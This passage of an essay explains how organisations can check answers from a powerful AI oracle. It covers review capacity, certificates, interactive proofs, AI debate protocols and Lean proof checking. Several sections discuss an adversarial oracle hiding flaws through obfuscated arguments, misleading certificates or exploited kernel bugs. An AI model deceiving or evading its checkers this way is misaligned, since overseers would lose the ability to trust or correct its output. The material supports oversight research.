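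Stenberg also quotes an example from Contrast Security, a company that sells security tools. Scanning a program of 1.8 million lines produced 3,560 findings and cost $315, about 9 cents per finding. Reviewing the findings at half an hour each would take 1,780 hours, roughly a year's work for one engineer, and cost $128,000, about $36 per finding.

The increase in bug reports to open-source projects is recent. According to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), a popular project used to get two or three a week, and some now get hundreds at once.

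### Checking or fixing?

People who work on these flaws disagree about which step is slowest. Valsorda (2026), who used to lead security for the Go programming language, says in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* that the slowest step is working out which findings are real. The experts Todd cites in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* say it is fixing the flaws.

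In November, the dashboard listed 5,087 flaws as disclosed and only 217 as fixed, or about 4%. This may understate the fixes, because Anthropic updates the list in infrequent batches, and VulnCheck itself had traced 442 published flaws to the company's work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) later reported 629 confirmed patches for the same number of flaws across 680 projects, which is still only about one in eight.

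A low count of fixes doesn't show whether checking or fixing is the slow step, because maintainers have to check a report before they fix anything. A flaw that has gone unfixed for three months may have spent nearly all of that time waiting to be checked. By Stenberg's account, checking is the slow step at curl. In other cases, fixing takes longer. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives the examples of software in critical infrastructure, which is hard to update, and flaws that require a change to a technical standard.

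AI can write fixes too, but people then have to check them. In *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, Bressers (2026) interviews a co-author of a study in which half of the AI-written security patches failed. At that rate, if each patch takes an hour to test, a maintainer spends an average of two hours testing for every patch that works.

*Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot project in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. Doing much of the checking before maintainers see anything protects their time, but somebody still has to do it.

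Checking capacity can also grow when organisations put effort into it. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) reports that notable organisations disclosed about 1,300 flaws of high or critical severity in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the previous monthly record. Many of the new findings therefore did get through the whole process. Large companies can move engineers onto the problem, which two volunteers with day jobs can't do.

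A backlog of unchecked security flaws is also dangerous in itself, because an attacker may find a flaw before anyone reads the report on it. An unchecked diet plan, by contrast, does no harm until someone follows it. Anthropic says that if one model can find a bug, another is increasingly likely to find it too, and it is cutting the time before it publishes serious flaws from 90 days to 30, starting with reports made in January 2027.

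### The enzyme that Claude found

In laboratory science, the slowest step may be neither checking nor fixing. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced a set of enzymes associated with a repeating DNA pattern that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. The search that found them took 21 hours. Kanchwala's *Anthropic's Claude Discovers New Enzyme System* (2026) reports that about 950 Claude agents analysed more than 200,000 sequences and that researchers then validated the finding with laboratory tests.

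Bassi (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* on 29 September that Anthropic's own experts didn't know what the enzymes were for, and the function was still unknown in early October.

The agents' answer was that an unfamiliar enzyme system exists, and the laboratory had tested that before the announcement. This isn't another case of slow checking, because the agents hadn't said what the system does and there was no answer to that question to check. A second reviewer for the DNA analysis would have added little. The scientists needed more experiments, which take time even when everyone agrees on what to do.

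This is one finding from one search, so the laboratory had very little to check. If the next search returned 500 candidate enzyme systems, the laboratory would have to choose which to test first, and checking might well become the slowest step.

### How many errors do human checkers catch?

The arithmetic above assumes that a full check works, but studies with planted errors suggest that expert readers often miss many of them. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, Schroter, Black, Evans and colleagues (2008) sent papers containing nine major errors each to 607 reviewers for a medical journal. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 errors, or 29%, in the first paper. Some then received training, which made little difference.

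If all errors were equally visible and reviewers missed them independently, four reviewers together would miss about a quarter of the major errors (0.71⁴ ≈ 0.25). In practice they would tend to miss the same errors, so they would probably miss more. These reviewers were doing ordinary journal reviews, which usually take a few hours and don't involve repeating the analysis. An organisation that counts such a review as a full check overstates its checking capacity.

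Checkers also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had volunteers look for tools in images resembling airport X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when 1 in 100 did. Checkers of a very accurate oracle are in a similar position, since they approve one good answer after another and may stop expecting a bad one, although searching an image for a tool isn't much like reading a proof.

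If one answer in five in the planted-error test contains a planted error, checkers will be more alert than usual, and the test will overstate their usual performance. A low rate gives a more accurate result but takes longer. At 2 planted errors in every 200 answers, the organisation would need about two years to collect results on 50 planted errors. A reasonable compromise might be to plant errors at a moderate rate all the time, so that checkers always work under test conditions.

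Checkers seem to miss more when they hurry, though the evidence is less clear-cut. Cohen (2006), in *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review*, analysed 2,500 code reviews at Cisco. When reviewers read faster than 450 lines an hour, they found fewer defects per line than average in 87% of cases. Simple code may explain part of this, because it is quicker to read and less likely to contain defects. Cohen's company also sold software for code review.

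Even a moderate effect can cancel the benefit of going faster. In the running example, 200 careful checks a month catch 80% of errors. Suppose a manager tells the staff to halve the time per check, and they then make 400 checks a month but catch only 50% of errors. One answer in ten is bad in both cases.

| | Careful checks | Hurried checks |
|---|---|---|
| Answers checked | 200 | 400 |
| Good answers approved | 180 | 360 |
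| Bad answers approved | 4 | 20 |
| Share of approved answers that are bad | 2.2% | 5.3% |

Good answers double, but bad ones increase fivefold. If an approved answer brings an average benefit of 1 and a bad one does harm of 20, the careful staff produce 184 − 80 = 104 units of value a month, and the hurried staff produce 380 − 400 = −20. Hurrying produces more value only if the harm from a bad answer is below about 12. The manager's monthly report counts approvals, so it would show output more than doubling.

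### Signs that the limit has been passed

An organisation that has exceeded its checking capacity may have no visible backlog, because its staff keep up by checking less carefully. The signs of this are shorter reviews, more approvals without comments, no rejections, and errors found only after someone has acted on the answer.

The last sign is the most serious, and academic publishing already has examples. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) reports that about one in twenty papers accepted in 2025 at two large computer science conferences contained at least two references that an AI had probably made up. Looking up a reference takes a minute, so probably nobody checked these. The paper also cites an estimate that AI wrote 21% of the reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference.

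Gan studied the same conference in more detail. Submissions rose from 1,565 in 2019 to 19,474 in 2026, but each paper still got about four reviews, partly because ICLR began requiring authors to provide reviewers. Capacity kept up when measured by the number of reviews, but the average review shrank from 507 words in 2022 to 439 in 2026, and reviewers' stated confidence fell from 3.77 in 2019 to 3.62 in 2026 on a five-point scale.

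These changes are small. Reviews in 2026 were still longer than in 2019, when they averaged 404 words, and most of the fall in confidence had happened by 2023. The correlation between reviewers' scores and papers' citations also fell, from about 0.55 to 0.38, but the newest papers have had little time to collect citations. The figures suggest some strain at ICLR, but only a test with planted errors could show whether its reviewers now miss more errors.

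Software companies face the same difficulty when they report how much AI-written code passes through human review. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that the volume of code doesn't show how closely people reviewed it, how many defects got through or whether reviewers changed any decisions. Companies can easily count the decisions that reviewers changed. If reviewers approved 3,000 changes last month and rejected none, either the AI is extraordinarily good or the review has become a formality. Planting a few errors and checking whether reviewers catch them would soon show which explanation is right.

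*Flow-by-Flow* argues that review becomes nominal when more material keeps arriving than reviewers can handle, and proposes limiting what enters review. Anthropic already does something like this when it agrees on a pace with maintainers before sending them a large batch of reports. Stenberg can't stop strangers from running an AI on curl and sending him the results, but an organisation with its own oracle has more control because it chooses how many questions to ask.

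## Asking questions whose answers are easier to check than to find

An organisation's checkers can get through more answers if it asks questions whose answers take less time to check. If a full check took six minutes instead of five hours, the staff in the running example could check all 10,000 answers without trusting the oracle any more than before.

How much this helps depends on how many valuable questions have answers that are much easier to check than to find. Computer scientists have studied the gap in difficulty between finding and checking answers since the early 1970s, and they can quantify it for some kinds of question.

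### A guest list with conditions

Suppose a host is deciding which of four friends to invite to dinner. The host has to satisfy four conditions, and each one offers three ways of satisfying it:

- Ana comes, or Ben comes, or Cal stays away.
- Ana stays away, or Ben stays away, or Dee comes.
- Ben comes, or Cal comes, or Dee stays away.
- Ana stays away, or Cal stays away, or Dee stays away.

Inviting Ana and Cal but not Ben or Dee works, as anyone can confirm by going down the list of conditions once. Finding that answer is also easy, because there are only 16 possible guest lists. With 100 friends there are about 10^30, and a computer that tried a billion a second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all. Checking one guest list against 400 conditions would still take a person less than an hour.

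Computer scientists call this puzzle 3-SAT, short for "satisfiability" with three options per condition. The answer here is "yes, the host can satisfy every condition", and the guest list is its certificate. A certificate is extra material that comes with an answer and lets a checker confirm it quickly.

NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square. P is the class of yes-or-no questions a computer can answer in polynomial time without a certificate.

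The definition of NP guarantees a short certificate only when the answer is "yes". If no guest list works, the oracle could list all 10^30 failures, but nobody could read them all. Nobody has found a type of short certificate that works for every such case, and most researchers doubt one exists.

### How big is the gap?

Nobody has proved that solving 3-SAT is much harder than checking a solution. Whether it is much harder is the P versus NP problem, which Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) listed in early November among the problems AI hadn't solved. Later that month, AI systems at Anthropic and OpenAI proved an algebraic analogue, VP ≠ VNP. Researchers had regarded it as a warm-up for P versus NP since the late 1970s, according to Aaronson's *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

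Many researchers used to assume something stronger about 3-SAT. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Impagliazzo and Paturi introduced in 1999, states that for some number c above 0, every method of solving 3-SAT with n variables (here, friends) needs at least 2^(cn) steps. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had refuted it. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the new method's running time, which is roughly 2 to the power of

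n × (log log n ÷ √log n),

up to a constant factor in the exponent. The part in brackets shrinks towards zero as n grows, which the hypothesis ruled out, but it shrinks extremely slowly. With 2^100 friends it is still 6.6 ÷ 10, or about two-thirds.

The gap for 3-SAT is therefore narrower than people assumed, but it hasn't closed. The method also gives no faster way to solve some other famous problems in NP, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities, because rewriting them as 3-SAT adds too many variables. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's method tries every possibility on any input that fits in a computer's memory.

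Whether P equals NP doesn't matter much to someone choosing questions, because the organisation only needs answers that are quick to check. If somebody found a fast way to solve 3-SAT, the organisation would no longer need an oracle for it, but checking a guest list would be as quick as before.

### Checking a matrix product

Matrix multiplication is a good example because the saving is easy to calculate. Suppose an oracle receives two square tables of numbers, A and B, each with 10,000 rows and columns, and returns a third table C that it says is their product. The school method of multiplying them takes 10,000 multiplications for each of C's 100 million entries, or 10^12 in total. Rūsiņš Freivalds, a Latvian computer scientist, published a much cheaper test in 1977:

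1. Toss a coin 10,000 times to make a column r of zeros and ones.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r.
4. Reject C if the results of steps 2 and 3 differ.

Multiplying a table by a column takes 10^8 multiplications. The test does this three times, so one trial costs 3 × 10^8.

A correct C always passes, while a wrong C fails at least half the time. If an entry in column j is wrong and every other coin toss is held fixed, switching the toss for j from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two results by the size of the error, so at most one of the two values can make the results match. Twenty trials therefore miss a wrong C with probability at most 1 in 2^20, which is less than one in a million. They take 6 × 10^9 multiplications, about 170 times fewer than the school method.

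Whether the checker catches an error can depend on r. For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the oracle returns a matrix C with 51 in place of 50. With r = (0, 1), step 2 gives (22, 50) and step 3 gives (22, 51), so the checker rejects C. With r = (1, 0), both steps give (19, 43), so the checker accepts C despite the error.

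The guarantee covers every wrong C, including one from an adversarial oracle, but only if the oracle commits to C before anyone tosses the coins. If the checkers always used r = (1, 0), for example, the oracle could put errors in the second column without being detected.

The size of the gap depends on the fastest way to multiply. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-written method that multiplies tables with n rows in roughly n^2.25 steps. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) highlights it among the results in that month's release. In November, OpenAI's AI proved that any method built from addition, subtraction, multiplication and division needs at least n^2.25 ÷ 2 multiplications and divisions. For n = 10,000, n^2.25 is 10^9, a thousandth of the number of steps in the school method. But the exponent leaves out constant factors, which can be enormous, so multiplying real tables of this size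 won't necessarily get faster.

Many researchers had expected the exponent for matrix multiplication to be 2, which would have given checking very large products almost no advantage over computing them. There is now a proven gap between checking and computing, at least for purely arithmetical methods. Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) notes that nobody has proved the same limit for circuits that work on individual bits.

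### Asking follow-up questions

A checker who can ask follow-up questions can confirm some claims that have no known short certificate. Suppose an oracle says that two photographs differ, but they look identical to the checker. The checker secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the photographs, shows it to the oracle and asks which it is. If the photographs are identical, the oracle can only guess, and its chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million. An oracle that keeps answering correctly has shown that the photographs differ, although the checker still can't see how.

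Interactive proofs use the same idea in mathematics and can confirm a "no" to the guest-list puzzle. Say there are 50 friends and 200 conditions, and the oracle claims no guest list works.

1. The two sides turn the conditions into a polynomial g with one variable per friend. It equals 1 for a guest list that satisfies every condition and 0 for any other list. The claim is now that g adds up to 0 over all 2^50 lists.
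2. The oracle sends the sum with the first friend's variable left open, as a polynomial of degree at most 200. The checker confirms that its values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed total.
3. The checker replaces that variable with a random number, and the oracle has to justify the resulting value in the same way, using the next friend's variable.
4. After 50 rounds every variable has a number, and the checker works out g directly.

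If the original claim is false, the oracle has to send a false polynomial, because the true one would fail the check in step 2. Two different polynomials of degree 200 can agree at no more than 200 points, so at a random point the false one almost certainly gives the wrong value. The oracle then has to defend that wrong value in the next round, and so on until the checker's own calculation exposes it. If the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime near 10^18, the oracle's chance of escaping detection is at most 50 × 200 ÷ 10^18, or 1 in 100 trillion.

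The checker needs only tens of thousands of arithmetic steps, while the oracle has to add up about 10^15 terms, a number that doubles with every extra friend.

Adi Shamir proved the general result, known as IP = PSPACE. Any question that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, even if finding the answer would take exponential time, has an interactive proof that a polynomial-time checker can follow. The guarantee holds against any oracle, however clever or hostile, as long as it can't predict the checker's random numbers. It also requires the question to have an exact mathematical definition and an honest oracle to have enough computing power to answer the checker.

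### Proofs that a checker can sample

If one line of a million-line proof is wrong, a checker who reads 100 lines at random will miss the error 9,999 times in 10,000. Babai, Fortnow, Levin and Szegedy showed in 1991 how to rewrite a formal proof so that sampling works. The rewritten text is only slightly longer, but it spreads the information in each line across the whole text, much as a CD spreads out its data so that a player can recover the music from a scratched disc. Any text offered in support of a false claim will then have faults in many places.

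The number of symbols the checker has to read grows only as a power of the logarithm of the proof's length. Babai and his co-authors pointed out that one reliable PC could monitor many supercomputers running unreliable software.

The PCP theorem later reduced each test to reading three randomly chosen bits. If one test catches a false claim one time in ten, 132 tests will all miss it less than once in a million, and together they read fewer than 400 bits.

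As in Freivalds' test, the oracle must commit to the text before the checker chooses which parts to read. The original proof must also spell out every step in a formal language, as proof assistants such as Lean require.

### Debate

Many important questions, such as whether a clause in a contract is fair, have no exact definition and take human judgement to answer. According to *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024), the main theorems about interactive and spot-checkable proofs are false if the computation can consult a "black box", such as a person whose verdicts nobody can reduce to a formula. The paper's solution is to have two AIs compete, an idea that Irving and others proposed in 2018 as AI debate.

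In the simplest version, one AI, the defender, writes out every step of its reasoning. Another, the critic, points to a step it says is wrong, and a person judges only that step, even if the argument has a million steps. An honest defender's reasoning has no wrong steps, but a dishonest defender's has at least one, which an honest critic can find by going through the reasoning.

The method is "doubly efficient" because neither the judge nor the honest AI has to do much work. If solving the problem takes T steps, the honest side needs about T × log T, and it wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The guarantee has three main assumptions:

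- The defender can write out its reasoning in a form that people could have checked in full, given enough time.
- Both AIs can predict human verdicts accurately.
- People judge single steps correctly.

People often disagree about a single step, so the paper also has a version in which each verdict is probabilistic. Suppose the AIs are reviewing research on caffeine and learning, and the defender says that 3/4 of people would find a serious flaw in a study. If the critic objects, human raters look at the study, and the defender wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 3/4. The number of verdicts needed doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but it does if the conclusion is sensitive to small errors in the verdicts.

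Even so, the number of verdicts can be very large. With K = 1, the lowest sensitivity in round numbers, the published protocol needs about 20 million verdicts for one disputed step. At a minute each, they would take more than 300,000 hours. The theorem requires only that the number stay constant, and a tighter analysis might reduce it a lot, but an organisation with 1,000 checking hours a month can't use the protocol as it stands.

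People are meant to judge debates during training, but once the system is in use, its answers go through without human feedback unless the critic objects. An organisation that relies on the critic's silence hasn't fully checked the answer, because the critic may be a copy of the oracle.

### Arguments that hide the flaw

In the original form of debate, the defender splits a claim into smaller claims, the critic picks one to dispute, and they repeat this until a person can judge what is left. But a dishonest defender can split an easy question into very hard ones. For example, it might offer 1,000 supporting claims that would each take a year to settle. The critic may know that one of them is false but be unable to find out which. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it has arisen in experiments as well as in theory.

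The simple version above avoids the problem by making the defender write everything out, which may be impractical for a large program. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) instead has the critic assign a probability to each smaller claim, and the defender has to challenge one as too high or too low. If neither AI can find the flaw, the critic can assign low probabilities and the defender can't show that any of them is wrong.

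An honest critic then wins on average, using about as much computing power as its opponent. An honest defender wins only if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't overturn the conclusion, so the protocol rejects some correct but unstable arguments. An early version of the paper defined stability wrongly and had an error in its main theorem, which three of the authors later found and fixed.

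*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) improves on this. In its example, the defender says that a statistical assumption is justified because two-thirds of published papers support it, and a bare majority would be enough. If the assumption isn't justified, the defender must have lied about at least 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6 of the papers. A critic who checks one of the supposedly supporting papers at random then finds a lie with probability at least 1/6 ÷ 2/3 = 1/4. But if the defender claims that only 50 of 99 papers support the assumption, a single lie could change the result, and the critic might have to read all 50. The new protocol lets the critic win by showing that the argument is this fragile.

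Suppose the status of each paper rests on 99 more claims of the same kind, and so on for five levels. The bottom level then has 99^5, or about 9.5 billion, claims, but each attempt by the critic has at least a 1 in 4^5, or 1 in 1,024, chance of reaching a false one. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do substantially better. Their guarantee holds for every individual question, whereas the 2025 one holds on average, and this difference matters if the oracle may be adversarial.

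*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that a judge can settle a debate about a calculation with s elementary steps by reading log₂ s + 3 bits. For a million steps that is about 23 bits: 20 to identify the step the critic disputes, one for the defender's result at that step and two for its inputs. The theorem assumes all-powerful AIs and a judge who never makes a mistake. It also limits the number of bits the judge reads, not the time this takes, and a person may need a long time to understand what the disputed step means.

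*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that an AI can win debates honestly and within the rules but still cause harm by disclosing, through the transcript, information that it shouldn't.

### Is judging work easier than doing it?

Outside mathematics, people disagree about how common the gap is. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, argued in a talk that evaluating work is easier than producing it in many domains (Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*). Spectators can tell who is winning a match they couldn't play in, and shoppers can choose a smartphone they couldn't build. Reviewers often miss bugs in code, but if an AI identifies the faulty line and an input that triggers the bug, they can easily confirm it. Leike accepts exceptions, such as encryption, which is much easier to do than to break.

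Leike hopes to use this to supervise AI in levels. At level one, people judge the work unaided. At level two, they use an AI assistant trained only on tasks they can judge themselves. At level three, they use level-two assistants, and so on. He says the main difficulty is knowing when to trust the assistant, since it may learn to recognise tasks that nobody can check.

Paul Christiano, who made a similar case in reply to Yudkowsky, points out that investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort it took to commit.

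John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks these intuitions come from a biased sample. NP contains only questions whose "yes" answers are easy to check, so we would expect checking to be easier than finding there. His counterexample is the task of writing a program that eventually stops. Writing one is easy, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will stop.

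Christiano replies that the customer can refuse an answer. A customer who asks for a program that stops, and receives one they can't judge, can send it back and ask for a simpler one. Wentworth responds that this fails if the program's author is trying to deceive the customer, because the program will look simple and the customer won't know to send it back.

Christiano agrees that this can happen, but expects that a third party could point out the trick and the reader would then see it. He looked at entries from a contest for innocent-looking programs that secretly misbehave, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone had explained them. Wentworth thinks this is weak evidence, because flaws that people can't recognise even after an explanation would rarely make it onto anyone's list of examples.

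Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate the claim that an answer has a flaw from the claim that it has none. Only the first usually has a short proof. For example, if a critic names the one 64-bit input on which the earlier program fails, the checker can confirm the failure by running the program once. To show by testing that no such input exists, the checker would have to try every possible value, which would take 584 years at a billion a second.

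Christiano and Leike are therefore mostly right about flaws, but only if the report of a flaw includes a demonstration. If a report to curl included a working attack, Stenberg's team could check it much faster than the hours or days it takes them now.

Wentworth is right about most safety claims, because they are claims that something doesn't exist. A program is secure if an intruder has no way in, and a drug is safe if it has no serious side effects. A critic can help people find and fix flaws, but when it finds no more, the checkers still have to judge how strongly that suggests none remain. That depends on what share of hidden flaws the critic finds, which experiments with AI critics have begun to measure.

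How much this matters depends on the stakes. Christiano says that delegating work requires only a reasonable chance of catching a bad answer. That is more than enough for the newsletter, but a critic that finds 90% of hidden flaws in the hospital's dosing software would still miss one in ten.

Wentworth also objects that people may not know what to check, even when nobody is deceiving them. Someone buying a chair can tell in a minute that it is comfortable, but may develop a sore neck after a month at the desk without realising that the chair is the cause.

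### Sorting questions by the cost of checking

An organisation doesn't have to settle this dispute before choosing its questions. It can sort them by what a check costs and what it is worth:

1. For each type of question, write down what would make an answer wrong before the oracle answers.
2. Measure the mean time that a full check takes.
3. Divide the value of a check by the hours it takes.
4. Start with the questions that give the most value per hour, and continue until the hours run out.

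The value of a check is the smaller of v and qL, as before. Suppose every answer in the running example is too risky to use unchecked, so a check is worth v, and that the month's 10,000 answers fall into three types. (The numbers are invented, and the table ignores answers that fail.)

| Type of answer | Answers | Hours per check | Value per answer | Value per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff rota that must follow written rules | 2,000 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
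| Bridge design | 4 | 100 | 500 | 5 |
| Change to a program | 7,996 | 5 | 10 | 2 |

If the staff check only program changes, they complete 200 checks worth 2,000. If they work down the table, they spend 200 hours on all the rotas, 400 on the bridges and the remaining 400 on 80 program changes. That makes 2,084 checks worth 4,800. They would do worse if they sorted by hours alone, because the bridges would come last and never be checked.

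*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* offers a rough first way to sort questions by how hard their answers are to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes as long as computing it, and fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. Answers are easiest to check when everyone agrees on what a good answer is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, and passing closely tracks real quality. The paper predicts that AI will solve every solvable task of this kind, because developers can train on it. If so, oracles will tend to be strongest where checking is easiest.

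Organisations can also make checking faster by preparing for it. An answer key makes a maths competition trivial to mark, and a good test suite does much the same for a coding problem. If a test suite takes 40 hours to write and cuts each check from five hours to six minutes, it saves time overall by the ninth answer. However, running the tests counts as a full check only if they cover everything that could go wrong, which is hard to ensure if the oracle may be adversarial.

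### Rewriting a question so that the answer carries a certificate

Often the same question is much easier to check if the organisation asks for more than the answer.

| First version | Better version | What the checker does |
|---|---|---|
| Is 8,633 the product of two primes? | Which two primes? | Multiplies 89 by 97 and confirms that both are prime |
| Can we staff the ward under these rules? | Give a rota, or a few rules that clash | Reads the rota against the rules, or confirms the clash |
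| What is the most profitable plan? | Give a plan and a proof that no plan earns more | Adds up the profit and follows the proof |
| Is this program secure? | Find an input that breaks it | Runs the program on that input |

The middle two rows show that some claims that no solution exists have short certificates. If the oracle answers that no rota works, it might include the explanation that Saturday night needs five anaesthetic nurses and the hospital employs only four. Not every impossible rota has such a simple explanation, but asking for one takes little effort.

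For the profitable plan, suppose a bakery earns €3 on a loaf and €2 on a tray of rolls. It has flour for 100 items in total and oven space for at most 60 loaves. The oracle recommends 60 loaves and 40 trays, which earn €260, and says that no plan earns more. Its certificate is "double the flour limit and add the oven limit":

2 × (loaves + trays) + loaves ≤ 2 × 100 + 60 = 260.

The left-hand side, 3 × loaves + 2 × trays, is the profit, so no plan can earn more than €260. The checker has confirmed this without looking at any other plan. Every solvable problem of this type, known as linear programming, has such a certificate, even with a million variables.

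The last row is weaker. A breaking input proves that the program is insecure, but if the oracle doesn't find one, the organisation has learned little unless it trusts the oracle. It would do better to ask for a program in a restricted form that rules out whole classes of attack. Many websites do this with their users' comments, accepting only plain text with a few simple formatting marks rather than trying to work out whether a piece of raw web code is harmless.

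The organisation can also set a time limit and reject any answer that its checkers can't confirm within it. This makes Christiano's "send it back" a rule. The rule rejects some correct answers, and it protects against deception only if checkers must confirm an answer to approve it, rather than just fail to find an error.

A certificate also shows only that the answer is correct for the question as rewritten. A rota can follow every written rule and still assign the same nurse to every Sunday night shift for a year, because nobody thought to write a rule against it.

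## When a program does the checking

If a program can check an answer's certificate, an organisation can check more answers by buying computers instead of hiring people. Mathematics has gone further with this kind of checking than any other field. In November 2026, a program checked a 17-million-line proof in just over three minutes.

### How a proof assistant works

About a century ago, the mathematician David Hilbert defined a proof exactly, as a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from two earlier statements of the form "A" and "if A, then B" (Nesterov, 2026, *Can AI truly prove anything?*). The last statement is the theorem. Anyone can check such a list without understanding it, but mathematicians almost never write one because it would be far too long.

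A proof assistant makes such proofs practical. The user supplies a proof and a formal statement, which is the claim written in a formal language with an exact definition for every term. A part of the program called the kernel checks each step of the proof against fixed rules of logic. If the kernel accepts the proof, the statement follows from the axioms, no matter who wrote the proof or why. The kernel is small so that people can examine it closely.

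Users build on a library of earlier results instead of starting from the axioms each time. According to Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, most mathematicians who use proof assistants choose Lean, whose shared library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions. Human experts have checked the definitions.

Writing formal proofs used to be the main obstacle. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack equal spheres, took about 20 work-years and ran to 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had produced in 11 days. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) estimates that the computing to solve an open problem costs about $110 on average, and that writing the solution in Lean costs another $940. These figures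 are rough and leave out a few far more expensive problems.

A program can check a finished proof very quickly. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that a checker called con-leche checked the 17-million-line proof in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 processor threads. A person reading one line every ten seconds would need about 47,000 hours, which is nearly four years' work for the staff in the running example. Separate proofs can also be checked on separate computers, so doubling the number of computers doubles the number of proofs that can be checked at once.

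### Valid, faithful and important

People who say that a program has "verified" a theorem may be running together three questions, which Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, keep apart:

- Is the proof valid?
- Does the formal statement say what people meant?
- Does the result matter?

The kernel settles only whether the proof is valid.

A formal statement can easily differ from the claim it was meant to express. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a two-line attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Lean accepts this as well-formed, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

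People would soon notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. For example, any claim about "every even prime greater than 2" is true because there are no such numbers, so a kernel would accept a proof of it.

Careful people make subtler mistakes, such as one from the Kepler project that Kallel and El Louadi describe. The project had to show that the density of any packing inside a ball of radius r is at most π/√18 + c/r. The intended claim was that a single number c works for every packing, but the flawed version allowed a different c for each packing. That is a weaker claim, just as "everyone has a mother" is weaker than "one woman is everyone's mother".

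Kallel and El Louadi, using an idea from the philosopher James Fetzer, argue that a program can't also check whether the formal statement S says what the question meant. A program can compare a formal statement only with another formal statement. To check S, someone would have to supply a second formal version of the question, S′, and then check that S′ says what the question meant. At some point, a person has to read a formal statement and judge that it is the right one.

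So no program can prove that a statement is faithful, but a program can still catch mistakes. Venturim, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *What Has Actually Been Proved?*, had language models judge whether Lean code stated the same results as the papers it came from. With each of two models, their system classified about 92% of 98 items correctly. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), human reviewers agreed with an AI agent on 67 of the 70 statements that it had passed as faithful. A tool that accurate would save a lot of reading, but these tests involved accidental mismatches, and an adversarial oracle would look for mismatches that the tool misses.

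Whether a result matters is even further from what a kernel checks. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (2026), the Princeton computer scientist Mark Braverman encourages mathematicians to decide what they want to happen to their subject instead of asking what will happen to it. An organisation with an oracle also has to decide what it wants when it estimates an answer's value.

### Checking a proof that a machine wrote

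Buzzard's post sets out four tests for a Lean proof, which come to the following procedure:

1. Read the formal statement and every definition it relies on, and confirm that it says what it should.
2. Compile the code on an isolated machine, because unfamiliar code could delete files while it compiles.
3. Put the statement in a separate file that imports only trusted definitions, and have a program confirm that the submitted code proves exactly that statement.
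4. Export the raw proof and run it through several independently written kernels.

Only step 1 requires a person's judgement. Step 3 guards against code that changes the meaning of a word. If a 13-million-line library redefined "prime" somewhere, a theorem about primes could look correct but mean something else. The checkers also list the axioms the proof uses, since an extra axiom could make anything provable.

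Step 4 guards against faults in the kernel, like those that let through the supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture. Breitner (2026) says in *Riemann con leche* that discoveries of these bugs spiked in 2026 because AI models had become very good at finding them. He hasn't seen an AI agent try to exploit one unless asked to, but an adversarial oracle would have good reason to try.

People have responded by writing more checkers, and a public comparison site now lists 36. Breitner responded with con-leche, a checker that comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof, assuming ordinary set theory is consistent. Some program had to check that proof too, so a small risk remains. Still, an oracle would now have to find a flaw shared by many separately written programs, including one with its own correctness proof.

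### The ten results of August

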